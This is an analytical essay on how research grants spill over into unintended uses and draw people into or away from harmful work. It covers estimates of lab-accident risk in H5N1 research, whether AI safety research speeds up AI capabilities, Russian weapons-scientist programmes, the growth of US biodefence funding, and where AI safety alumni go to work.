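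Most writers on research policy treat all these spillovers as benefits. Cohen et al. (2026) count them among the reasons to value the Department of Energy's programme, and in the Lundquist College of Business' *The Spillover Effect of R&D Funding*, Lanahan complains that policymakers overlook them by focusing on jobs or direct returns. A funder worried about misuse can agree and still be uncomfortable that three-quarters of the patents belonged to people the Department had not chosen. An earlier draft by Lanahan and Myers put the share at roughly 80%. Private research may spread less widely, since Dyevre (2024) finds that patents from publicly funded research are cited by patents in a wider range of classes.

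### Why patents are a poor guide to harm

Patents record uses that their owners expect to make money from and are willing to describe in public. They therefore exclude nearly everything that biosecurity funders fear, such as plans to attack people with a virus.

Counting patents also gives each one the same weight. Only about 3% of the extra patents in the NIH study were for drugs that reached late-stage trials or approval, and a few of those probably account for most of the value. Harm is likely to be even more concentrated. A thousand laboratories could use a new virology method safely before one person used it to start an epidemic, and a study of those thousand would find no harm.

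It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the ratio of three spillover patents to one holds for harmful uses. But for harmful uses too, a project's stated purpose is a poor guide to where its results will go. If roughly half the commercial uses of research on one disease concern other diseases, a reviewer who considers only what the applicants intend will miss a large part of how the research is eventually used.

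AI is a partial exception, because one of the harms funders worry about is commercial. If an AI company uses a safety method to build a more powerful product, the method should appear in papers, patents and product announcements. An economist could count these appearances, though the count would be too low if companies keep their best methods secret.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Accidents are easier to study than attacks because laboratories have to report some of them. The best-known estimate concerns experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The US government paused funding for such work in 2014. Two supporters of the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, then tried to work out how dangerous it was. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on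 Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied five quantities:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × share of people infected × world population × share of infected people who die

They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from US reports of accidents with select agents. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, which implies a chance of at least 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They took the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, 5% to 60%, from simple models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that a laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.

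Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's roughly 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper death rate is close to that among people known to have caught H5N1, and the lower one represents a much weakened virus. They calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for every year that one laboratory did this work.

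The paper gives the death toll of such a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure seems to be a misprint, probably for 20 million. The paper's assumptions multiply to about 17 million to 1.6 billion, and a 0.01% chance of killing 2 million people would mean 200 expected deaths, not 2,000. If 20 million was the intended figure, the final estimate is about right.

They repeated the calculation with records from a US government institute's own laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. With that rate, they calculated between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths for each year of full-time work by one person.

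Lipsitch and Inglesby presented this as an illustration for others to improve. They noted that the true risk could be lower, because many of the laboratories doing such work take extra precautions, vaccines and drugs might contain an outbreak, and a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread among people. The risk could also be higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other biosafety levels, which makes the infection rate at level 3 look lower than it was, and because countries with weaker standards might take up the research.

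### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had made one of the ferret-transmissible viruses, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that historical averages ignored his team's precautions. He started with the same US accident reports but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus, which put the chance of a viral infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then lowered this estimate for each precaution, and did the same for the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on.

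He ultimately estimated that a laboratory with ten workers would cause an infection that spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. That rate is about 40 million times lower than the chance of a pandemic in the first calculation. The table breaks the gap into its parts and includes the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

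| Reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by about | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| No reported infection involved a virus, and only ten people have access | 14 | Even with no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be 0.15% a year |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | No data support this figure |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The original accident rate already reflects vaccination against many pathogens |
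| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure, and the drug has to work on the new strain |
| Infected workers give off less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | It does nothing if the infection goes unnoticed |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could spread among humans |

Some of these reductions are reasonable. A laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff is surely safer than an average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that a risk assessment should take this into account. The larger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the reductions as if each precaution would work or fail independently, when a single mistake could defeat most of them at once.

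In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported three such mistakes, with anthrax, Ebola and bird flu. Each time, staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or didn't know it contained a dangerous contaminant. The recipients had no reason to wear protective equipment, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine, and the first laboratory's safety cabinets could not protect them.

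Lipsitch and Inglesby, citing earlier work by Ord and others, point out that a very low risk estimate also has to account for the chance that the method behind it is wrong. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly mistaken, and that the true risk is then the low end of the 2014 estimate, 0.01% a year. The overall risk would be one in 10 million a year. That is still small, but it is more than 3,000 times what Fouchier calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so the reliability of his argument matters more than the figure he reached.

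Accepting part of Fouchier's argument lowers the 2014 estimate. If his precautions make an infection ten times less likely, and treatment makes an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, as the clinical data suggest, the estimate falls to a low of 25 and a high of 28,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. A grant for one year of this work would need large benefits to justify the risk at the upper end of that range, but not at the lower end.

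Neither side was neutral. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had already argued for stopping the experiments, and they wanted people without a stake in the outcome to carry out the official assessment.

### What ferrets can tell us about people

Fouchier's last reduction also calls the benefits into question. He and others had justified the experiments partly as a way to learn which wild viruses might cause a pandemic. If viruses adapted to ferrets don't spread well among people, an escape would be less dangerous, but the experiments would also be less useful for identifying those wild viruses.

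Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which one in four of the viruses made in ferrets would be dangerous to people and nobody could tell which. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate but still be very high. Health officials who looked for the same mutations in wild viruses, however, would be pursuing a harmless strain at least three times out of four.

Later evidence supports a middle position. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) compared how readily different subtypes of influenza spread in the two species. Transmission between ferrets explained 66% of the variation in transmission between people, although samples were too small to classify a particular virus with confidence. The correlation makes it harder to dismiss the danger of a virus that spreads between ferrets, and it suggests that the experiments have some value as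 a warning, which Lipsitch and Inglesby had doubted.

B has the same problem, because the effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the virus's genes. The mutations in two well-known H5N1 experiments did not reliably have the same effect even in other H5N1 viruses. One mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign made no difference in the 2009 pandemic strain. If B's list also works only for the strain that the team studies, it will be less useful to both attackers and manufacturers. A funder should therefore make the same assumption about the list's reliability when estimating its benefits and its harms.

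### Later estimates and the accident record

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, later assessed the US research in much more detail. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the annual probability of an accident causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. This range covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than the 2014 estimate. But even if the lowest figure were divided equally among a hundred laboratories, the risk from each would be several thousand times higher than Fouchier calculated for his.

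*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* then extends the figure to the world. It doubles the risk to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged to be about as serious as accidents, and multiplies by four, assuming a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or roughly one pandemic every 125 to 6,000 years. Natural influenza pandemics have come about every 30 years, so on these figures research adds about 0.5% to 25% to the natural risk. Fouchier was probably right that the next pandemic is more likely to come from nature, but at the upper end research adds substantially to the risk.

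*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* describes 639 reports of possible releases from US laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, and nobody died or infected anyone else. This record is somewhat reassuring, but none of the infections was viral, so it provides little evidence about what would happen after an infection with a highly transmissible influenza virus.

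Lipsitch and Inglesby, however, mention accidental infections at high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and argue that most countries miss some cases because they don't routinely test staff for past infection. Some scientists also think a laboratory accident caused the 1977 influenza epidemic. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened, and that containment was much weaker then than it is now.

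These records don't help estimate the risk of deliberate misuse. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, notes that such risks are especially difficult, if not impossible, to estimate with confidence, because they depend on what malicious people decide to do. Gryphon's judgement that misuse is about as serious as accidents isn't based on anything like 2,044 laboratory-years of observation. This matters a great deal for B, whose risks depend on how the team did the work. If it built and grew escape mutants, the accident estimates would be relevant, after adjusting for how dangerous the mutants were. If it worked out the list using harmless fragments of the virus, little could escape, and almost all the remaining danger would come from readers misusing the list.

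### Whether safety research makes AI more capable

In AI safety, the usual worry about spillovers is that safety research will also make AI systems more powerful in general, an effect called a capabilities externality. Safer models are often more useful, so it can be hard to tell safety progress from capabilities progress.

*Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to check. It examines benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models, and asks whether those that supposedly measure safety really measure general ability. The first step is to collect the scores of dozens of chat models on general tests and combine them into one capabilities score for each model. This is the weighted total that captures as much as possible of the difference between the models. The second step is to rank the models by this score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and see how closely the rankings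 agree. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank in the same order on a safety benchmark and on general tests, except that the last two are swapped. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.9, so the safety benchmark adds little information beyond the general tests. A correlation near zero would mean that it measures something else.

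Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capabilities. For example, a model that knows more will repeat fewer popular misconceptions, so it will do better on a test of truthfulness even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. A developer can then present ordinary progress as progress on safety, the practice the paper is named after. The paper also compares the benchmarks with the computing power used to train each model.

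A high correlation may only mean that more powerful models do better on the safety test, not that safety research makes AI more powerful. It is therefore more useful as evidence about additionality than about spillovers. If scores on a benchmark rise whenever models improve, AI companies will raise them anyway, so a donor has little reason to pay for that work. *Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a badly designed test might not track anything. The results describe models from 2024 or earlier, so a funder who wants to rely on them should repeat the calculation with current models.

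A developer could measure part of the spillover directly by training two copies of a model, one with a new safety method and one without, and comparing them on general tests. This would show whether the method itself makes a model more capable, but not whether researchers elsewhere had learned something from the idea and used it in another way.

The lie detector in Application A would probably look harmless in both tests. It wouldn't change the model, so it wouldn't raise the model's scores. Any spillover would come from what the team learns about how such models work, and neither test would detect that.

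### The dispute over human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at pairs of answers from an AI model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Developers then train the first model to give answers that score highly. Paul Christiano, one of the OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy at the time of its grant, helped develop the method for safety reasons. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would struggle to define in code. They hoped AI systems could learn other human goals the same way.

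The method also proved commercially useful. In 2022, OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that often rambled or ignored what users wanted. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach and brought AI to a mass audience. Critics therefore argue that safety researchers supplied a necessary part of the product that set off a rush of investment in AI.

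Christiano defended the work in January 2023, arguing that training on human judgements was the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want, and that researchers had to get it working before they could study harder problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers written by people works nearly as well, and companies would have developed the feedback method themselves once it became valuable enough. He argued that holding it back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump. He guessed that his work on this and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

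His argument about imitation has some support. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, training on human-written answers already improved GPT-3 considerably, and feedback improved it further. Usable chatbots would probably have arrived without the feedback method, but the tests don't show how much later, or whether the first one would have caused the same excitement. Much of ChatGPT's influence came from the attention and money it drew to AI, which can't be measured by comparing answers.

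The argument about a sudden jump is weaker as a guide for funders, because people could use it to justify almost any work that makes AI more powerful. Christiano was also judging his own research. Someone who blames ChatGPT for the investment race might think the method brought powerful AI forward by a year, which would differ from Christiano's estimate by a factor of about a hundred. Nobody can determine who is right, because we can't observe how AI would have developed after 2017 without the method.

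A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argued more generally in 2023 that such spillovers are usually small. He observed that people associated with AI safety who have advanced capabilities were mostly trying to do so. GPT-3, for instance, was not a by-product of safety research. The one exception he could think of was applied work on human feedback. He also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that contributes by accident. If so, the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount would advance capabilities as much as 60 full-time capabilities researchers, a very small number compared with the staff of the large AI companies.

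This is persuasive for the average project, but averages are a poor guide if a few projects do most of the harm. One large harmful spillover could outweigh many harmless projects, just as one large success can make up for many failed long shots. If human feedback did bring powerful AI forward by months, it would matter little that the other safety projects had hardly any effect.

### How one funder worded an exclusion

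In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for an AI safety programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. To avoid funding work that was mainly about making AI perform better, it excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Under this rule, a team couldn't justify a grant to make a medical AI more accurate by arguing that it would make fewer dangerous mistakes. That seems right, since companies already have good reasons to pay for accuracy. Reviewers can also apply the rule to a written proposal without predicting how anyone else will use the results.

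A commenter in an online discussion of the programme argued that the rule is worded much more narrowly than some people thought, and doesn't exclude all research with high capabilities externalities. It excludes work that makes a system safer only by making it more competent. It doesn't clearly exclude research that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, which could make the model both more capable and more dangerous. It also doesn't exclude tools for understanding how models work, even if they prove more useful for building stronger models than for making them safe.

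The objection is correct, and A shows why it matters. A lie detector wouldn't make a model more accurate, so A would easily pass the NSF's rule, however much its methods helped AI companies. Human feedback might also have passed in 2017, because its stated purpose was to teach goals that nobody could write down, not to raise scores on standard tests. The rule deals with how a project is supposed to make AI safer, but a capabilities externality depends on what else the project does.

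If the NSF had written a broader rule excluding everything that might help someone build a stronger model, it would have ruled out most research on how models work, including much of what safety researchers consider important. The narrow wording keeps out mislabelled projects, but reviewers still need another way to judge the harder cases.

### How precise an estimate can be

A funder can hope to estimate spillovers to within about a factor of two if it can average over many similar projects. The two estimates of patents per $10 million of NIH money, 2.7 and 3.6, are within that range of each other, although each has a wide margin of error. A developer measuring how much a safety method changes a model's scores on general tests can probably do at least as well, because it can repeat the experiment.

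Estimates of laboratory accidents are much less precise. The upper end of the 2014 estimate was 700 times the lower end, and Gryphon's range for the probability alone covers a factor of fifty. A funder can sometimes still decide with a range this wide. If a grant would pay for a year of work on a virulent, transmissible virus and the lowest credible estimate is 2,000 expected deaths, the funder can decide without knowing whether the true figure is 2,000 or a million. Most of the disagreement about the numbers also stops mattering if the team will use a weakened strain that can't spread between people.

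No range is worth calculating for the misuse of B's list or for the effect of A's methods on the pace of AI. A funder who writes down one in a million has no more evidence for it than for one in a thousand or one in a billion. The funder can still compare versions of the same project without knowing how large the original risk was. B is less dangerous if the team keeps its list private, and less dangerous still if it never grows the mutant viruses. A is less likely to help companies build stronger models if the team releases the finished detector but not every tool it built along the way.

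## Whom grants draw in and whom they draw away

The team behind Application B can keep its list of mutations private, but no funder can tell the team's staff where to work once the grant ends, or stop other laboratories from taking up the subject. These lure effects take four forms:

- Newcomers move into harmful work, or close to it, because money is available there.
- People leave harmful work, or never start it, because a grant gives them something else to do.
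- People train for safe work and later take their skills to harmful work.
- Organisations and other donors follow a funder's lead.

The evidence is uneven. Officials have counted grants for research on dangerous pathogens, researchers have asked Russian scientists whether they would work in hostile states, and AI safety programmes have surveyed their alumni. Hardly any of these figures show what people would have done without the money. The evidence on organisations and donors consists only of individual cases.

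### Paying weapons scientists to stay at home

Between 1991 and 1994, Russian state funding for science fell by 75%. Western governments feared that scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell that knowledge abroad, so they began paying these scientists to do civilian research at home. One of the largest programmes was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States set up. By the end of 2007, it had funded projects worth $785 million with 69,218 participants, or about $11,000 per participant.

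*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) used a survey to test whether such money worked. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball 2008) describes the survey's methods. A Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists between November 2002 and January 2003. It drew some from the ISTC's lists of successful and unsuccessful applicants and chose the rest at random from staff who had never applied. Gerber and Ball then weighted the answers to match the make-up of the whole population. Only 7.4% of the scientists the firm reached refused to take part.

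According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, 21% of the Russian scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among the rest. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian ones. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

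That is a large difference, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have better contacts and prospects, which would make a job in North Korea less tempting anyway. The comparison with holders of Russian grants, who had also won a competition, deals with part of this problem. The interviewers also told all respondents that the survey would evaluate Western aid programmes, so recipients of Western grants had a reason to give answers that made the programmes look good.

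The survey missed some of the people who mattered most. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons refused access to its institutes, and the interviewers visited only "open" institutes, which mixed civilian and military research. The sample therefore included people who had never worked on weapons, although the abstract of Ball and Gerber's article calls them weapons scientists. Those who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go to a hostile state than their colleagues. The firm also replaced 130 of the scientists it first selected because they were working abroad or somewhere distant. If any of them had already gone to a hostile state, the survey missed them.

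If we generously assume that Western grants caused the whole gap of 13 percentage points, then at $11,000 per participant, the ISTC would have spent about $87,000 for each scientist who stopped considering such a move. That would be a bargain if the scientist could build a nuclear weapon and would otherwise have left. But most of the scientists who said they would consider leaving probably never went.

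There is better evidence that grants can keep people in science. The financier George Soros funded emergency grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed. To get the money out quickly, the organisers required applicants to have at least three publications since 1988. Scientists just above and just below that line were otherwise similar, so Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, could compare them much as if a lottery had assigned the grants. For scientists near the line, a grant more than doubled their publications and made them significantly more likely to stay in science. This shows that modest grants can change careers when the alternative is very little money, though it doesn't show that the scientists stayed away from weapons.

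### Who received the money

*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined a similar programme at the US Department of Energy. The Department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. The auditors found complete payment records for 97 projects, which had paid 6,453 people. Of these, 54% did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received 40% of the money, or $10.1 million.

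The programme's own guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. One project proposed a team of 27 but eventually paid 152 people. Staff lists were hard to check because participants declared their own backgrounds and the Russian government would not release their CVs. Some participants may have concealed weapons experience, in which case 54% is too high. The 97 projects were not a random sample, so the share for the whole programme could differ.

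More worryingly, 972 of the people paid were born in 1970 or later, too late to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. If those institutes still did weapons research, grants meant to draw people out of it may have drawn new people in. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, the American weapons laboratory where Ball worked, defended paying younger scientists by arguing that older ones pass on their expertise. That is a reasonable argument for reaching a weapons designer's students, but it doesn't do much to justify helping the institute hire more young scientists.

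The ISTC faced the same criticism. In a Lincoln Daily News (2011) story, a critic said the center's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good it did. Its defenders credited it with building a civilian research community almost from nothing, in a country where 85% of scientists had once worked in military laboratories. Both views could be right, because a grant can move one scientist to civilian work while also paying for the building where another designs missiles.

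Nobody knows how many weapons scientists went to hostile states. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 people from the Soviet biological weapons programme had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody had counted those in countries of concern. It also reports that a former director of one of the programme's institutes, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. Knowledge sometimes spread abroad even when scientists stayed home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe foreign students learning about weapons technology at institutes in the former Soviet Union, including Iranians on a course in St Petersburg that the Russian government closed in 1998.

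The audit is more useful to a funder than the survey. The survey suggests that a grant can make a dangerous job less attractive, but the audit shows how easily the money can go to people who were never likely to take such a job. If B's team wants credit for hiring a virologist away from riskier research, the funder should ask for the virologist's name and what they would otherwise do.

### The boom in biodefence

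In late 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The US government responded by spending far more on biodefence, which includes research on vaccines and drugs against biological weapons. The annual biodefence budget of NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, rose from $33 million in 2000 to almost $1.7 billion in 2005. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) also reports that the number of biodefence research grants rose from 82 to an estimated 887.

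Access to dangerous organisms grew too. NIAID funded two large national laboratories, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, with space for work at the highest level of containment, and planned 14 to 17 smaller ones around the country. The aim was protection, but each new laboratory gave more people the chance to cause an accident or steal a pathogen. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters had come from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. (A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from.)

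Some of the growth in grants was only relabelling. NIAID had paid for studies of anthrax and plague from its general microbiology budget, and it moved many of them to biodefence when that money arrived. But relabelling can't account for most of an elevenfold increase. Kyle Myers found in the NIH's competitions that scientists seldom move far from what they already study, so many of the new recruits were probably microbiologists who had worked on something less dangerous.

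In early 2005, 758 microbiologists signed an open letter to the NIH's director complaining that biodefence was drawing money, institutions and researchers away from the study of ordinary bacteria, which they said mattered more to public health. The letter compared grants from 1996–2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. NIAID objected that the later period was eight months shorter, so the table scales the later figures up to five years.

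| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible biological weapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Harmless bacteria and similar microbes used as models | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

So the shorter period explains some of the decline but not most of it. NIAID's other objections were stronger. The letter counted only grants that had passed through four review panels, although 30 panels were reviewing applications on bacterial physiology by 2004, up from 21 in 2000. It also relied on searching project summaries for organism names, but the word "plague" appears in many summaries of projects that don't study plague.

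NIAID reported that its non-biodefence grants rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. These totals cover all the institute's subjects, so they could hide a decline in basic research on bacteria. NIAID also reported more grants for bacterial physiology, but the increase coincided with the biodefence money, and some of those grants may have been for biodefence. *Biodefense spending by the numbers* (Miller, 2005) examined both sides' data and found them inconclusive. According to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, 77 of the NIH's own scientists nevertheless joined the criticism.

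Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said in California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* that the $1.5 billion a year was new money. He said that if the NIH had refused it, other departments would have spent it on biodefence without the NIH's scientific review. He was probably right that refusing the money would not have made it available for ordinary microbiology. But researchers can still leave a field whose own budget is growing if another field offers them more.

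Both sides counted grants, so neither showed how many people had moved. In addressing whether researchers were leaving other fields, NIAID said that fields change and that scientists would bring their existing knowledge with them. It pointed out that influenza researchers had been well placed to study SARS when it emerged in 2003. That is a good defence of movement between fields, but in making it NIAID conceded that biodefence was drawing people in.

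This episode is little guide to the effect of a single grant. B would cost about 1/5,500 of what NIAID spent on biodefence in 2005, and nobody would build a laboratory in response to a grant of that size. If B attracts imitators, it will be because of its findings or its funder's reputation.

### Where people trained in AI safety go to work

Critics of AI safety training programmes worry that these programmes produce researchers for the companies racing to build more powerful systems. The mentoring programme MATS has published the most information about its alumni. In 2024, it surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working on alignment or control (making AI systems pursue the intended goals, or limiting the damage if they don't), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) was working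 on AI capabilities.

Two more alumni who worked on capabilities replied too late for the main results. Including them raises the share to three out of 74, or 4.1%.

The true share could be higher, since people who had left for a capabilities team might not have wanted to tell MATS. If a fifth of the roughly 85 non-respondents had done so, the share would be about 11%. A 2025 check of public profiles makes that less likely. It found that about 30 of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, or 4.5%. The check didn't rely on survey replies, but the researcher worked quickly and had to judge from job titles what people did.

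More recent figures from MATS look just as favourable but are harder to interpret. MATS has trained 446 fellows and says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. It states elsewhere that the 80% applies only to people who finished before 2025. A survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, but MATS describes the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply.

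In that survey, 32 alumni said the programme had helped them by improving their technical or research skills, 30 by strengthening their CVs and 24 through professional connections. A capabilities team would value all of these as much as a safety team would, so the low share of alumni who join capabilities teams seems to reflect their preferences more than their abilities. That share could rise quickly if salaries at AI companies keep rising or safety jobs become scarce.

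Whether a 4% share is acceptable depends on how much harm each of these people does. If 78% of alumni do safety work and 4.1% do capabilities work, the programme does net harm only if the average person in the second group does more than 19 times as much harm as the average person in the first does good. (This assumes that none of them would have done the same work without the programme.) That seems unlikely for ordinary engineers, but less so for someone who starts a company or makes an important discovery.

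Defenders of these programmes sometimes argue that adding equal numbers of capabilities and safety researchers helps because it improves the ratio between them. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra capabilities researchers would also speed up AI, leaving safety researchers less time to finish their work. The ratio alone can't show whether having more safety researchers makes up for the lost time.

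The surveys also can't be used to determine what counts as harmful work. Alumni on AI companies' safety teams generally described their work as alignment or control. One Long-Term Future Fund manager considers such jobs good for the world but opposes taking other jobs at those companies, while some critics object to both. A funder has to decide which view it holds before it can interpret the figures.

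### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise ordinary jobs, and to sell them to the companies that train the agents. Epoch's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which supported the group because good forecasts could help people prepare for powerful AI.

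Critics saw the new company as the worst kind of lure effect. Donors who worried about AI had paid for several years of research that gave the founders expertise, contacts and a reputation, and the founders were now using these to speed up the AI development the donors feared. Some thought the company showed that Epoch's research had been helping work on AI capabilities all along.

The founders did not think they had betrayed anyone. They argued that automating work would make people enormously richer, and later that full automation would come no matter who built it. They had also argued publicly against some common fears about AI while still at Epoch. On their account, the grants paid for useful public research by people who never shared all the donors' views.

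Both accounts can be true. Epoch's data did help many people who worry about AI, and Epoch carried on without the three founders. The grants may have made little difference to their careers, since able AI researchers had plenty of other job options in 2025. But the founders would have found it harder to raise money without the reputation Epoch had helped give them. A funder could have reduced this risk by supporting only people who agreed with it, but their forecasts would have been less trustworthy.

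This case shows why a funder shouldn't rely on the percentage of alumni who go into capabilities work. Three people would hardly change that percentage, even if their company mattered more than all the other alumni combined. A single case can't show how often this happens.

### What happens when the money stops

Refusing a grant can also push people towards harmful work. In 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, one of its managers, who had recently turned down a job at Anthropic, guessed that the shortage was increasing the number of researchers there. He knew of people interviewing for Anthropic's capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job related to safety. He strongly suspected that grants would have made many of the good applicants he couldn't fund less likely to join such a company.

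He also expected grants for beginners to carry more risk than grants for people who could already get a job at an AI company and chose not to. That seems right, because learning machine learning on a grant gives a beginner new options, while an experienced researcher who takes a grant is mostly giving up an option they already had. The second kind of grant is closer to the payments to Soviet weapons scientists, and it raises the same question about whether the person would have left without the money.

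The best measurement of what people do when funding stops comes from *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of NIH-funded laboratories by Wei Yang Tham and three colleagues. They linked university payments to tax and census records to follow everyone from professors to students, then compared staff whose laboratory's grant had lapsed for more than 30 days with staff whose laboratory's funding continued without a break.

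When a laboratory's only major NIH grant lapsed, the people who worked there became 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely not to be working in the United States. Around half of the people affected seem to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, and trainees were among the worst affected.

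This supports part of the fund manager's claim. Even a short funding gap can permanently change where people work, especially those with the least security. But the biomedical researchers who lost their funding mostly ended up worse off, whereas an AI safety researcher who joins an AI company often earns far more. The study therefore shows that gaps push people out, but not that they push AI researchers into capabilities work.

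The 29% of MATS respondents who were doing independent research are the most exposed, because many of them live from one grant to the next. One wrote that "working with short term grants is too stressful for me now". Application A's students would be in a similar position after two years. The funder could reduce this risk cheaply by deciding on any renewal six months before the money runs out.

### Organisations and donors that follow

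Organisations adapt to funding in ways that can outlast the reason for it. By 2007, a senior Russian official had told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that his country's scientists no longer needed the Department of Energy's programme. The Department had no plan for ending the programme and had extended it to Iraq and Libya. GAO found that 97% of the Department's spending on the Libyan projects went to its own national laboratories for management and oversight. Similarly, a university that builds a high-security laboratory with a biodefence grant has to either find dangerous pathogens to study there for decades or pay to maintain an empty building.

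Other donors may also treat a grant as a recommendation. Linch Zhang described donors who copied what they wrongly thought the Long-Term Future Fund had chosen. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI may have reassured others in the same way, though nobody has shown that it did. Suspicion can also deter donors. In 2023, one reader said they would have given the Long-Term Future Fund $300,000–400,000 that day if they hadn't suspected that AI safety was really a way of paying for more powerful AI. One of the fund's managers replied that he couldn't honestly promise that the fund did more good than harm.

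A funder can't work out from these stories how much money one of its grants will attract. It could start to find out by asking each grantee, a year after the grant, who else had given money and whether the grant had influenced those donors.

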